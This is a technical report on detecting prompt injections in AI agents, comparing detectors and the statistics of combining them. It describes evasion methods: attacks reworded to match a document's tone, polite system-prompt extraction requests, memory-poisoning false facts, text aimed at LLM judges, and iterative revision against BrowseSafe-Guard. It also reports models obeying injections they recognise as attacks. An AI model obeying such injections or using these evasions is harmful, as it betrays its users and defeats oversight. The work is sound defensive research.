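Some detectors look for a change of style within a document, assuming that an attacker writes differently from the document's author. An attack written in the same tone and level of formality as the document removes that signal. Prompt-shield includes a detector of this kind, which compares neighbouring stretches of text and flags sharp shifts in style. It had a perfect F1 score on documents that Munirathinam made to test it, where the attacks imitated system messages in capital letters and the surrounding text was calm business prose.

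Munirathinam then tested the style detector on 50 new business documents, including emails, meeting notes and wiki pages. Twenty were clean, and 30 contained attacks reworded to match the tone of the surrounding text. The detector caught none of the 30 attacks, so the 95% interval for its recall is 0% to 11%. It also flagged two of the 20 clean documents, both wiki pages. Munirathinam attributes these false alarms to switches between lists and prose, which are real changes in style.

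Style may still be a useful signal. All 30 attacks matched the register of their documents, so the test contained none of the abrupt changes that the detector looks for. Many attackers will never see the document around their text, so a comment on a web page or an entry in a database may stand out. But a developer can't rely on attackers to mismatch the style, and the detector only works on fairly long texts, which rules out most tool outputs.

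The full detector caught 22 of the 30 attacks, or 73% (56% to 86%), with its neural classifier switched off. Its style check caught none, so its pattern rules and comparison with known attacks account for all 22. The results depended heavily on the attack's goal.

| Purpose of the attack | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% |
| Giving the model a new role | 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% |
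| Misusing a tool | 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% |
| Overriding instructions | 3 of 6 | 19% to 81% |
| Extracting the system prompt | 1 of 6 | 3% to 56% |

These Wilson intervals suit small samples, but they treat the six attacks in each group as independent. The 30 attacks came from eight templates, so at least two of the five groups used a single template. A perfect score in one of those groups could be one success repeated six times. The test is good evidence that some camouflaged attacks get through, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

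### Requests for hidden instructions phrased as routine business

The detector did worst on attempts to extract the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and normally hides from users. These attacks read like administrative requests, for example on behalf of an auditor who needs to check a configuration. Munirathinam notes that they and the overrides most resemble requests that a legitimate operator might make.

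Some attack purposes are harder to disguise than others. An attack that sends data out usually has to name a destination, such as a web address or an account, and one that misuses a tool has to request a particular action. These details often remain after rewording, so a pattern rule can look for them. A request to show the system prompt needs neither a destination nor a tool action, so polite wording can remove nearly everything a rule would recognise.

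The part of prompt-shield that compares texts with known attacks tolerates some rewording. It aligns each text with about 80 attack templates, as biologists align DNA sequences, and gives partial credit for listed synonyms. In a separate test, it caught 19 of 20 plainly worded attacks (95% confidence interval 76% to 99%), but none of 20 versions that Munirathinam reworded using knowledge of the synonym lists (0% to 16%). The reworded attacks kept their meaning, so a detector that measures meaning might still catch them.

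That suggests better training could fix many misses of this kind. A business document seldom has a good reason to include a request for an assistant's hidden instructions, however polite the wording. A detector could learn to recognise the request itself, although chatbot manuals and articles about AI security would then probably cause false alarms.

### False facts and preferences that contain no command

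Some attacks state a false fact and rely on the model to act on it, without asking it to do anything. They are especially dangerous for agents with long-term memory, which may store the statement and treat it as their own knowledge in later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this memory poisoning in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. In one of their examples, a document describes entering a password on an outside website as standard company procedure. In another, an email claims that the user prefers to skip security checks.

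The researchers call an attack strong-signal if it contains recognisable markers, such as a command to remember something, and weak-signal if it reads like an ordinary fact, preference or record of past work. They tested four defences, then retrained or adapted three of them with examples of memory poisoning.

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks caught, before and after | Weak-signal attacks caught, before and after | Harmless inputs flagged, before and after |
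|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4%, 74.5% | 42.5%, 42.3% | 1.0%, 2.7% |
| CommandSans | 68.3%, 72.8% | 28.3%, 43.3% | 45.0%, 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 51.7%, 48.3% | 18.3%, 46.7% | 0.3%, 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9%, not retrained | 10.7%, not retrained | 53.3%, not retrained |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, had the best results before retraining but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues don't say how many attacks these rates are based on, but PromptArmor's figures would fit catching 152 of 180 strong-signal attacks and 51 of 120 weak-signal ones. If those counts are right, the 95% intervals for its detection rates are 78% to 89% and 34% to 51%, and the gap is too large to be chance.

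Some of the weak-signal attacks that Dash and colleagues tested must be distinguishable from legitimate content, because PromptArmor caught 42.5% of them while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. Some probably contain a clue, such as an unfamiliar web address or advice to weaken security. Dash and colleagues describe weak-signal attacks as indistinguishable, which fits the remaining attacks better. But PromptArmor's misses don't prove that no detector could catch them.

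They also conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, but PIGuard's results are more mixed. Its recall on weak-signal attacks rose by 28 points, but its FPR also rose from 0.3% to 5.3%, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more inputs overall. A comparison at the same FPR would settle the question. Retraining CommandSans improved all three figures, although it still flagged 8.7% of harmless inputs. Adapting PromptArmor didn't help.

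The harm from a missed false fact depends on how the agent manages its memory. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of the false facts, and 5.9% of those influenced a later session. Hermes stored 64.5%, and 42.1% of those influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. The researchers attribute the difference to Hermes's looser storage rules and to the way it loads stored memories into every new session. Stricter storage rules can therefore reduce the damage even if no detector recognises the attack.

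### Do the missed attacks work?

Misses would matter less if they were mainly attacks that a model would ignore anyway. To check this, Biswas asked two Qwen2.5 models with no other protection to summarise the documents containing the 210 attacks. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 43% on the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Detector | Model | Success of missed attacks | Success of caught attacks | Share of successful attacks that the detector missed |
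|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 7 billion | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3 billion | 43% | 43% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 7 billion | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 3 billion | 41% | 45% | 53% |

Missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones. The intervals allow a modest difference in either direction, but the detectors were not clearly better at catching the attacks that worked. On this data, multiplying the miss rate by the rate at which the model usually follows injected instructions would therefore give a fair estimate of how often attacks get past the detector and succeed. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught only about 11 attacks, too few for a useful comparison, and missed 97% to 98% of the successful ones.

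Rewording can also weaken an attack. Biswas had a language model rephrase 91 of the attacks to make them look harmless, and both detectors missed more of them. But attack success fell from 38.5% to 15.4% for the versions chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2, and to 19.8% for those chosen to evade ProtectAI v2. The rewording that hid the instructions from the detectors seems to have also made the target model less likely to follow them.

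An attacker who can see how the agent responds can recover much of that loss. *BrowseSafe++* tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each, with up to 64 attempts per task, and used the result of each failure to revise the injection. Revision raised the success rate from 0.5–4.0%, depending on the agent, to 30.7–95.4%.

They repeated the test on one agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard in front of it.

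| Attempts allowed | Attack success without the detector | Attack success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, yet it lowered the attacker's success rate after 64 attempts by less than ten percentage points. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages it had let through. It gave more protection on tasks where the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, cutting success from 82.1% to 66.7%. The researchers made the attacks unusually easy by resetting the agent after each failure and telling the attacker which parts of the goal the attempt had missed. Someone who plants text on a public website may learn much less. Even so, the results show that a detector can have high recall on fixed attacks and still do little to stop a persistent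 attacker.

Models also obey injections that they can recognise. Across fifteen models, the researchers recorded 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection while doing a task. In 74% of them, the same model flagged the page when asked separately to look for attacks. Asking the model for a separate verdict could therefore catch many attacks that it would otherwise obey, but these verdicts also bring false alarms.

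### Which misses could more training fix?

Training helps most when the text itself contains evidence of an attack and the detector has not yet learned to use that evidence. BrowseSafe-Guard is the best example. *BrowseSafe++* trained it on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, and rewarded it for scoring the attacked page higher than its clean copy. The detector therefore couldn't learn to rely on a page's subject or layout.

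The resulting model, with only 0.8 billion parameters, beat all sixteen larger or general-purpose models in the test on F1. With thresholds chosen for few false alarms, it flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of harmless pages. Its F1 scores at those thresholds imply that it caught about 97% of attacks in HTML and 83% to 84% in the other two text formats. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models, flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. The general models had no special training and didn't see the user's task, so the comparison doesn't show how well they could do with more help. And since 96% of the injections are explicitly worded, the results are weak evidence about whether the same training would work on subtler ones.

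A better threshold may sometimes be enough to fix the misses. Biswas also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a judge. At the threshold set on typed prompts, it missed 80.5% of the behaviour hijacks but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Its AUC was 0.909. A lower threshold would catch more attacks and still leave few false alarms. Biswas therefore attributes the judge's misses to the threshold and those of the other three detectors to poor training. However, an AUC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee good recall at an FPR of 1%, and Biswas doesn't report the judge's recall at a threshold set on the documents.

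Attackers can address the judge directly, a weakness the trained classifiers did not share. Adding text addressed to the judge raised its miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9% on about 210 attacks. The same text made the attacks easier for the classifiers to detect, cutting the miss rate from 55.7% to 4.3% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 68.1% to 18.6% for ProtectAI v2.

A detector that reads only the text can't reliably judge some requests, however many examples it is trained on. A request on a web page to translate the answer, for example, is usually an attack, but it is harmless if the user asked the assistant to follow the page's instructions on language. To judge such a request, a detector needs to see the user's task and be trained to compare the request with it.

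Knowing the user's task may not be enough to detect false facts. A note about how to connect to the office network is relevant to a user with a connection problem whether or not the note is true. Judging it requires knowing who wrote it and whether that person has the authority to set network policy. Likewise, a stated preference should count only if it came from the user. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend that agents record where each memory came from, keep outside content separate from what the user has said, and check new entries against what the agent is allowed to store and do. These checks would stop a stranger's email from setting the user's preferences, however natural its wording, but not a false statement sent from an account the attacker had taken over, because the agent would have reason to trust the recorded source.

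## When does blocking on any one alarm beat averaging the scores?

Detectors that measure different signals often miss different attacks. In the tests by Biswas, for example, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught most of the misinformation attacks that ProtectAI v2 missed. A gate can run several detectors on each text, but it then needs a rule for turning their outputs into one verdict. Five rules are common:

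- An OR rule blocks a text if any detector's score reaches that detector's own threshold. Each detector is then a separate detection path.
- An AND rule blocks only if every detector raises an alarm.
- A majority vote blocks if more than half of them do.
- A weighted average multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results and applies one threshold to the total. With equal weights, it makes the same decisions as a plain sum.
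- Stacking trains another model on labelled examples. It takes the detectors' scores as its inputs and learns how to combine them.

OR, AND and majority vote use only each detector's verdict, so a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. Weighted averages and stacking use the scores themselves.

### Recall and false alarms under OR and AND

Suppose two detectors have recalls R₁ and R₂ and false-positive rates p₁ and p₂. Suppose also that they are conditionally independent: among attacks, an alarm from one detector doesn't change the chance of an alarm from the other, and the same holds among harmless texts. An OR rule then misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, which has a probability of (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂). An AND rule catches an attack only if both detectors catch it. In 2007, Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*,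 gave the resulting rates:

| Rule | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| OR | R₁ + R₂ − R₁R₂ | p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ |
| AND | R₁R₂ | p₁p₂ |

For example, suppose one detector has a recall of 60% and another has a recall of 50%, each at an FPR of 1%. OR gives a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1.99%, while AND gives a recall of 30% and an FPR of 0.01%. OR has nearly 200 times as many false alarms, so these figures don't show which rule is better. A fair comparison adjusts the detectors' thresholds so that both rules have the same total FPR.

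Real detectors are rarely independent. Even without independence, the FPR of an OR rule is at least the larger of p₁ and p₂ and at most their sum, and its recall is at least the larger of R₁ and R₂.

### Dividing the false-positive budget

A developer who wants to keep the whole gate's FPR to α has to divide it among the paths. With equal shares, each of n paths can have an FPR of about α/n, by the same calculation as for the windows of a long document. For a total of 1%, each path can have an FPR of 0.501% if there are two independent paths, or 0.201% if there are five.

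Each new path therefore requires stricter thresholds on the existing ones. Giving half of a 1% false-positive budget to a second path would lower the recall of Jacob and colleagues' best detector from 94.8% to 87.8%. To recover that loss, the second path would have to catch at least 57% of the attacks the first now misses (7.0 of 12.2 points), at an FPR of only 0.5%. A second detector that uses the same features as the first is unlikely to catch that many.

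Splitting the FPR budget equally between paths is simple but not always best. The developer should shift budget towards the path where a small increase in FPR catches the most attacks that every other path misses. A path that catches many attacks may warrant only a small share if the other paths already catch the same ones.

### Two worked cases at a 1% false-positive rate

The choice between OR and averaging depends on how many signals each attack affects. In this example, two independent scores each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) on harmless text. An attack that raises a score by 4 moves that score's mean to 4 and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The total FPR is 1% throughout.

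In the first case, each attack raises only one score, by 4. Half of the attacks raise score 1 and half raise score 2.

- **OR.** Each path has an FPR of 0.501%, which puts its threshold at 2.575. The raised score exceeds this with a probability of Φ(4 − 2.575) = Φ(1.425), or 92.3%. The other score adds less than a tenth of a point through lucky false alarms.
- **Sum.** On harmless text, the sum of the scores has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414, so the threshold is 2.326 × 1.414 = 3.290. On attacks, the sum has a mean of 4 and the same spread. Recall is Φ((4 − 3.290)/1.414) = Φ(0.502), or 69.2%.
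- **One path alone.** The threshold is 2.326. The path catches Φ(4 − 2.326) = 95.3% of the attacks that raise its score and 1% of the others, an average of 48.1%.

The sum does worse than OR because it includes a score with no evidence of the attack. That score's random variation raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.29, while the attack still adds only 4 to the sum.

In the second case, every attack raises both scores by 2. The sum again rises by 4, so its recall is still 69.2%. Under OR, each path catches Φ(2 − 2.575) = Φ(−0.575), or 28.3%, of attacks. Both paths miss an attack with probability 0.717², so OR's recall is 48.5%. A single path used without the other catches Φ(2 − 2.326), or 37.2%.

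| Rule at 1% FPR | Each attack raises one score by 4 | Each attack raises both scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 92% | 49% |
| Sum | 69% | 69% |
| AND | 10% | 58% |
| One path alone | 48% | 37% |

Under AND, the gate blocks an input only when both detectors flag it, so each can have an FPR of 10% while the gate's is 1% (10% of 10%). Each detector can therefore use a lower threshold, which makes AND better than OR when both have some evidence of an attack. When only one has any, the gate catches the attack only if the other also flags it by chance.

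Majority voting also does poorly when an attack raises only one detector's score. With three detectors and a rise of 4 in that one score, a majority vote catches about 11% of attacks, compared with 90% for blocking on any one alarm and 49% for summing the scores.

Adding more paths widens the gap between OR and the sum. The table shows recall at a total FPR of 1% when each attack still raises only one score by 4.

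| Number of paths | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 69% |
| 5 | 87% | 30% |
| 10 | 82% | 14% |

OR loses some recall with each added path because every threshold has to rise to keep false alarms from increasing, but the rise is small because the top end of a normal distribution is thin. The sum, by contrast, takes in more irrelevant variation with every path. The sum does better if each attack raises all the scores by 2. With five paths, it then catches 98% of attacks, compared with 65% for OR.

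Many real attacks probably fall between these extremes, with one strong signal and some weaker ones. With two paths and a strong signal of 4, OR and the sum both catch 93% of attacks when the weaker signal is about 1.4. The sum is better when the weaker signal is above that, and OR is better when it is below. The exact figure depends on the normal distributions assumed here.

### Why the best rule changes

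The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also defines the ideal ROC curve, explains both results. The best rule blocks a text if its likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold η. This ratio is how likely the text's scores are among attacks divided by how likely they are among harmless texts.

Hardt and Recht prove this by constructing a cost that the rule minimises. In simplified form, the cost is

η × FPR + (1 − recall).

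The rule in the lemma minimizes the miss rate plus η times the FPR. Blocking a set of scores lowers the miss rate by the share of all attacks with those scores, and raises the FPR by the share of all harmless texts with them. The sum therefore falls exactly when the likelihood ratio is above η, which is when the rule blocks. A rule with higher recall and the same or lower FPR would have a smaller sum, so no such rule can exist.

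For a single normal score x that attacks raise by s, the likelihood ratio is exp(sx − s²/2). When every attack raises two independent scores by 2, their ratios multiply:

exp(2x₁ − 2) × exp(2x₂ − 2) = exp(2(x₁ + x₂) − 4).

This depends only on the sum of the scores, so the sum is the best rule in that case. No other use of the two scores could catch more than 69% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%. If attacks raised the scores by different amounts, s₁ and s₂, the best rule would be a sum weighted in proportion to those amounts.

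When each attack raises only one score, the attacks are a mixture of two families. The likelihood ratio is then the average of the ratios for the two families:

½ exp(4x₁ − 8) + ½ exp(4x₂ − 8).

The larger score almost entirely determines this ratio. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give terms of about 27 and 0.009. The ratio therefore behaves like the maximum of the two scores, and an OR rule with equal thresholds is the same as a threshold on that maximum. Using the exact ratio instead would raise recall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

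The best rule in both cases combines the scores into one number and applies one threshold to it. In principle, a well-fitted soft combination therefore can't do worse than OR, provided it can take the right form. Logistic regression on the raw scores, a common choice for stacking, is a weighted sum with a threshold. On the mixture of two equal families, no choice of weights gives a recall above 69%. A decision tree or a small neural network can approximate the maximum of the scores and so come close to 92%.

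A stacking model only has to rank texts correctly by likelihood ratio, especially near the threshold. It doesn't have to estimate the ratio accurately because, as Hardt and Recht point out, any increasing function of the ratio gives the same decisions once the threshold is adjusted.

If real traffic contains both attacks that raise one score and attacks that raise both, a gate can block on the sum as well as on each score. Suppose half of the attacks raise one score by 4 and half raise both scores by 2. Blocking when either score is high enough catches 70% of attacks, and blocking on the sum alone catches 69%. A gate that uses all three tests, with a third of the FPR budget for each, catches at least 72%. The overall gain is small, but this gate catches at least 90% of the attacks that raise only one score, compared with 69% for the sum alone.

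### When the detectors give only a verdict

Some commercial detectors return only "attack" or "harmless", so there are no scores to average. With n such detectors, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of alarms, each with its own likelihood ratio. Barreno and colleagues found that the best rule ranks the patterns by that ratio and blocks as many from the top as the FPR limit allows.

The two detectors in the earlier example, with recalls of 60% and 50% and an FPR of 1% each, give this ranking if they are independent:

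| Alarms | Share of attacks | Share of harmless texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| Only the 60% detector | 30% | 0.99% | 30 |
| Only the 50% detector | 20% | 0.99% | 20 |
| Neither | 20% | 98.01% | 0.2 |

Blocking only the top pattern gives the AND rule. Adding the next pattern gives the 60% detector alone, and adding the one after that gives the OR rule. Of the 16 possible rules, only these three, blocking nothing, and blocking everything are worth considering. Choosing randomly between two of these rules can achieve any FPR between theirs.

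Barreno and colleagues prove that OR and AND are always among the best rules for independent detectors that do better than chance. If the detectors aren't independent, it's possible that neither rule is among the best. In one of their examples, an alarm from the first detector alone was 3.75 times as common among attacks as among harmless inputs, while alarms from both were only 3.25 times as common. So when the first detector had raised an alarm, an alarm from the second was slight evidence that the input was harmless, even though the second detector did better than chance on its own. A vote that gives both detectors positive weights always counts the second alarm as evidence of an attack.

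### How weighted averages lose in practice

Averaging probabilities can hide a strong alarm even when the detectors are accurate. Suppose two independent detectors output true probabilities of attack for traffic that is half attacks. One text gets 0.999 from the first detector and 0.20 from the second, while another gets 0.60 from both. Both texts average about 0.60, so almost any threshold on the average treats them alike.

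The strength of the evidence for an attack differs greatly between the two texts. In one, a probability of 0.999 corresponds to odds of 999 to 1, and a probability of 0.20 to odds of 1 to 4. Because the detectors are independent, these odds multiply to about 250 to 1 in favour of an attack. In the other, each detector gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 2.25 to 1. Adding the logarithms of the odds would rank the texts correctly.

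Real detectors' scores are also rarely comparable. In separate tests, an FPR of about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988 for Prompt Guard 1 and 0.028 for ProtectAI v2. A score of 0.03 from ProtectAI v2 would be enough to raise an alarm by itself, but it adds only 0.015 to an equal average of the two, and ordinary variation in Prompt Guard 1's score could easily outweigh that. OR avoids the problem by giving each detector its own threshold.

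A developer can also put the scores on a common scale before combining them, for example by replacing each score with the share of harmless texts that score at least as high. For every detector, a value of 0.001 then means that only one harmless text in 1,000 scores as high as the text being checked. The combined result still depends on whether the developer adds the values or takes the most extreme one.

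Weights fitted to one mix of attacks can also fail badly on another. If 90% of the attacks in the training data raise score 1 by 4 and the other 10% raise score 2 by 4, the weighted average with the highest recall puts about 96% of the weight on score 1, so a rise in score 2 barely changes the average.

We can also fit an OR rule to this mix. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 exp(4x₁ − 8) + 0.1 exp(4x₂ − 8), so score 2 must be ln(9)/4, or about 0.55, higher than score 1 to be equally strong evidence. For a total FPR of 1%, the thresholds are about 2.39 and 2.94, which give path 1 an FPR of 0.84% and path 2 0.16%. The last column of the table shows what happens if attackers later reverse the mix.

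| Rule at 1% FPR | Recall on the training mix | Recall on the reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, fitted | 86% | 11% |
| Sum with equal weights | 69% | 69% |
| OR, fitted thresholds | 94% | 87% |
| OR, equal thresholds | 92% | 92% |

Fitting the OR rule to the expected mix of attacks gains one or two points on that mix. If the mix reverses, the fitted rule loses about six points, and the weighted average loses 75. Equal thresholds seem safer against attackers who can change their methods, because recall is the same for both attack families and attackers gain nothing by switching.

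OR with equal shares is also easier to set up, because the developer can set the thresholds with harmless text alone and needs attacks only to measure recall. Fitted weights and stacking need a collection of attacks that resembles future ones. Detector rankings agreed poorly in Liu's tests, which suggests that published benchmarks may not provide such a collection.

Even with the right mix, a small sample can lead to the wrong rule. Coetzee, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Bayesian Classification and Feature Selection from Finite Data Sets*, illustrate this with two yes-or-no features, whose four patterns have true likelihood ratios of 2.0, 1.4, 0.75 and 0.5. When they drew 40 examples from each class and estimated the ratios by counting, chance reversed the order of the second and third patterns.

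A gate that blocked the two patterns with the highest estimated ratios would have appeared to catch 62.5% of the positives at an FPR of 37.5%. It would actually have caught 45% at an FPR of 35%. With the correct ranking, a gate could have caught 58% at the same FPR. Estimating the ratios from the counts therefore led to a worse rule and made that rule look better than it was. Separate test data would have corrected the estimated rates but would not have improved the rule.

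The danger grows with the number of detectors. Ten yes-or-no detectors have 1,024 possible patterns of alarms, and many of those will be missing from any ordinary test set. Coetzee and colleagues show that, in the worst case, guaranteeing the correct ranking may require exponentially more data as the number of features grows. A rule chosen in advance is much easier to measure, because the precision of the measurement depends on the number of examples, not the number of detectors. But at an FPR of 1%, 1,000 harmless texts provide only about ten false alarms, too few to fit many weights reliably.

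### Two published weighted scores

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, combine three detectors in a gate against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A trained classifier gives a probability P_C that the prompt is harmful. A retrieval system gives a score R for how closely the prompt resembles known harmful ones. A general language model, without training on labelled attacks, gives a probability P_Z by judging whether "harmful" or "safe" describes the prompt better. The combined score is

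S = w₁ × P_C + w₂ × R + w₃ × P_Z,

and the gate blocks the prompt if S reaches a single threshold.

When scores are combined in a weighted average, a detector can trigger a block by itself only if its weight is at least as large as the threshold. With three detectors weighted at one third each and a threshold of 0.5, both invented for this example, scores of 1.00, 0.10 and 0.10 total 0.40, so the prompt isn't blocked. Three scores of 0.55 would block it. If the weights add up to 1, the smallest is at most one third, so the threshold can be no higher than that if each detector is to be able to block a prompt alone. But at a threshold of one third, three mildly suspicious scores of 0.34 would also block the prompt.

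Sentra-Guard partly guards against this. When a prompt scores below the threshold, it still goes to a human reviewer if the combined score is close to the threshold or the detectors disagree. A strong alarm from one detector can therefore still lead to a block, but only after someone has read the prompt.

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, gives a formula with explicit weights for a gate that screens new entries in an agent's long-term memory:

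0.50 × watermark + 0.20 × validation + 0.30 × proactive > 0.50.

The application hides a statistical watermark in every legitimate entry it writes, and the watermark detector flags entries without one. The validation detector applies pattern rules. The proactive detector flags entries whose meaning is unusually close to a set of 16 probe questions.

No detector can raise the alarm alone under this formula. The total has to be above 0.50, and the watermark detector can contribute at most 0.50, as can the other two combined. Gowda doesn't specify whether the inputs are yes-or-no verdicts or graded scores, but this holds for any inputs between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no inputs, the gate blocks an entry only if the watermark detector and at least one of the others flag it.

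The effect is clearest for MINJA, an attack that plants false memories through ordinary queries. In Gowda's simulation, with ten planted entries, the watermark detector flagged all of them, the validation detector 40% and the proactive detector 7%. With yes-or-no inputs, the weighted formula could have caught at most 47%. An OR rule with the same three detectors would have caught them all, but with a false positive rate of at least 10%, because the validation detector flagged 10% of harmless entries.

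Giving the watermark detector a veto also creates a single point of failure. Gowda warns that watermarking fails silently if an agent's automatic storage bypasses the step that controls what gets written to memory. If the watermark detector then flagged nothing, the weighted gate could not raise an alarm, whatever the other detectors found.

The paper's appendix withdraws the weighted formula and states that the reported results come from an OR rule. That rule blocks an entry if any of three detectors raises an alarm: the watermark detector, the proactive detector, or MEMSAD itself, which measures an entry's similarity to recent queries. The rule leaves out the validation detector. Each of the three detectors had an FPR of at most 1%, so their combined FPR on the same data can't exceed 3%. Gowda gives a looser limit of 4%.

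## What have combined detectors achieved when measured?

Adding a detector to an OR rule can raise both recall and false alarms, so the combination is better than the original detector only if it catches more attacks at the same FPR. Only some of the studies below allow that comparison.

### An OR rule and a majority vote over the same detectors

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, applied both rules to text that agents read on web pages. The test has 991 attacks and 2,707 harmless comments, emails, image captions and pieces of interface text. They used five detectors:

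- **PromptArmor** asks a language model, here GPT-4o, whether the text contains an attack.
- **DataSentinel** is a language model with extra training against a simulated attacker.
- **Prompt Guard 2** is the version with 86 million parameters.
- **Known-answer detection** tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. If the word is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text.
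- **An embedding classifier** learns from the embeddings of labelled attacks and harmless texts.

The last two caught no attacks. The table shows the other three and several combinations. The counts are calculated from the published rates. So is the row for PromptArmor and Prompt Guard 2 combined, which the paper doesn't report.

| Gate | Attacks caught | Recall | False alarms | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
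| PromptArmor | 274 | 27.6% | 3 | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | 180 | 18.2% | 29 | 1.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 92 | 9.3% | 11 | 0.4% |
| OR, PromptArmor and Prompt Guard 2 | 297 | 30.0% | 14 | 0.5% |
| OR, all five | 305 | 30.8% | 46 | 1.7% |
| Majority vote, all five | 58 | 5.9% | 0 | 0.0% |

Adding Prompt Guard 2 to PromptArmor catches 23 more attacks and raises 11 more false alarms. With 1,000 harmless inputs per attack, that is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 175 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the other three detectors then catches only eight more attacks and raises 32 more false alarms. Blocking a random 1.2% of the texts that the first two detectors let through would have done equally well.

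Under the OR rule, all of each detector's false alarms add to the total because they don't overlap. The five detectors raised 46 false alarms between them, on 46 different texts. Attacks, however, often triggered several detectors, so much of what each new detector caught was already blocked.

The majority vote's low recall is weak evidence about voting in general, because two of the five detectors never flagged an attack. A majority required three alarms, so the vote caught an attack only when all three of the other detectors flagged it. Requiring only two alarms would have caught 183 attacks with no false alarms. PromptArmor alone caught 91 more attacks than that, with three false alarms.

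None of these comparisons is at equal FPR. PromptArmor outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold that could be lowered to match the OR rule's FPR. The paper reports recall at fixed FPRs for a few single detectors but not for the combinations.

The OR rule also raises false alarms more often on whole pages than on single texts. It flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. The average page had 6.7 such texts, so Liu and colleagues estimate that about 15.5% of harmless pages would raise an alarm if the false alarms were independent.

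A second test, with 2,022 attacked images and 948 harmless ones, showed a worse trade-off. GPT-4o alone caught 38.1% of the attacks and flagged 0.2% of the harmless images. Adding four detectors with an OR rule raised recall to 49.8% and the FPR to 13.8%. Randomly blocking enough of the images GPT-4o hadn't flagged to reach the same FPR would have raised recall to about 46.6%, so the four detectors added only about three points more than random blocking.

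Checking both a page's text and its screenshot looks more promising. The five text detectors together caught 3 of 216 attacks in pop-ups, while GPT-4o flagged 163 of the 216 screenshots that showed them. Liu and colleagues describe, but don't test, a rule that stops the agent if a detector flags either the text or the screenshot. Its FPR could be low, since PromptArmor and GPT-4o each flagged very few harmless items, though it would again be higher for whole pages.

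### One more path beside 26 pattern detectors

Munirathinam took the 26 pattern detectors in prompt-shield and added the path that aligns texts with known attacks. The software's rule is close to an OR rule. It takes the highest confidence from any detector and adds a bonus. Munirathinam criticises the bonus for counting related signals twice.

| Test data | Attacks caught, before and after | Harmless texts flagged, before and after |
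|---|---|---|
| deepset, a public collection of prompts | 1 and 14 of 60 | 0 and 0 of 56 |
| NotInject | No attacks | 3 and 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject, attacks sent by email | 978 and 980 of 1,000 | No harmless texts |
| AgentHarm, requests to agents | 44 and 44 of 176 | 56 and 56 of 176 |
| AgentDojo | 17 and 18 of 35 | 11 and 14 of 97 |
| Synthetic business documents | 24 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 50 |

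The largest gain is on deepset, where recall rose from 1.7% to 23.3% with no new false alarms. But deepset has only 56 harmless texts, so the true FPR could still be about 5% even with no false alarms observed. On NotInject, the FPR rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. The path raises a text's score when a verb like "show" appears next to a noun like "instructions", so it can flag a harmless request such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration".

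Across the five public datasets, the path added 16 detections and 13 false alarms. It recognises attacks that the pattern detectors miss, but the test doesn't establish a better trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, because Munirathinam did not adjust the thresholds to hold the false-positive rate constant, and the gain in recall and the extra false alarms come mostly from different datasets.

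The software's style detector made no difference on the five public datasets because it ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens, and most texts in those datasets are. On the synthetic documents, it caught the same six additional attacks as the alignment path, so using both was no better than using either. Paths that work in entirely different ways can still be redundant on a particular set of attacks. Munirathinam also built those documents knowing what both paths measure. The style detector failed on later documents whose attacks matched the tone of the surrounding text.

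In another test, Munirathinam shortened 20 attacks so that the style detector would ignore them, and the full software still blocked all 20. However, its trained classifier had flagged every one, so the result isn't evidence that combining detectors helped. With the classifier switched off, the pattern rules and the alignment path caught 14. The other paths therefore provide some backup, but the test contained no harmless texts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms they add.

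### Blends compared at the same false-positive rate

Akinrele and Gowda do compare detectors at equal FPR, which makes their study the most direct evidence on soft blending. They trained on 694 prompts, repeated this with three different splits of the data, and used four tests:

- **Familiar** prompts came from the same sources as the training data, with 109 attacks and 40 harmless prompts.
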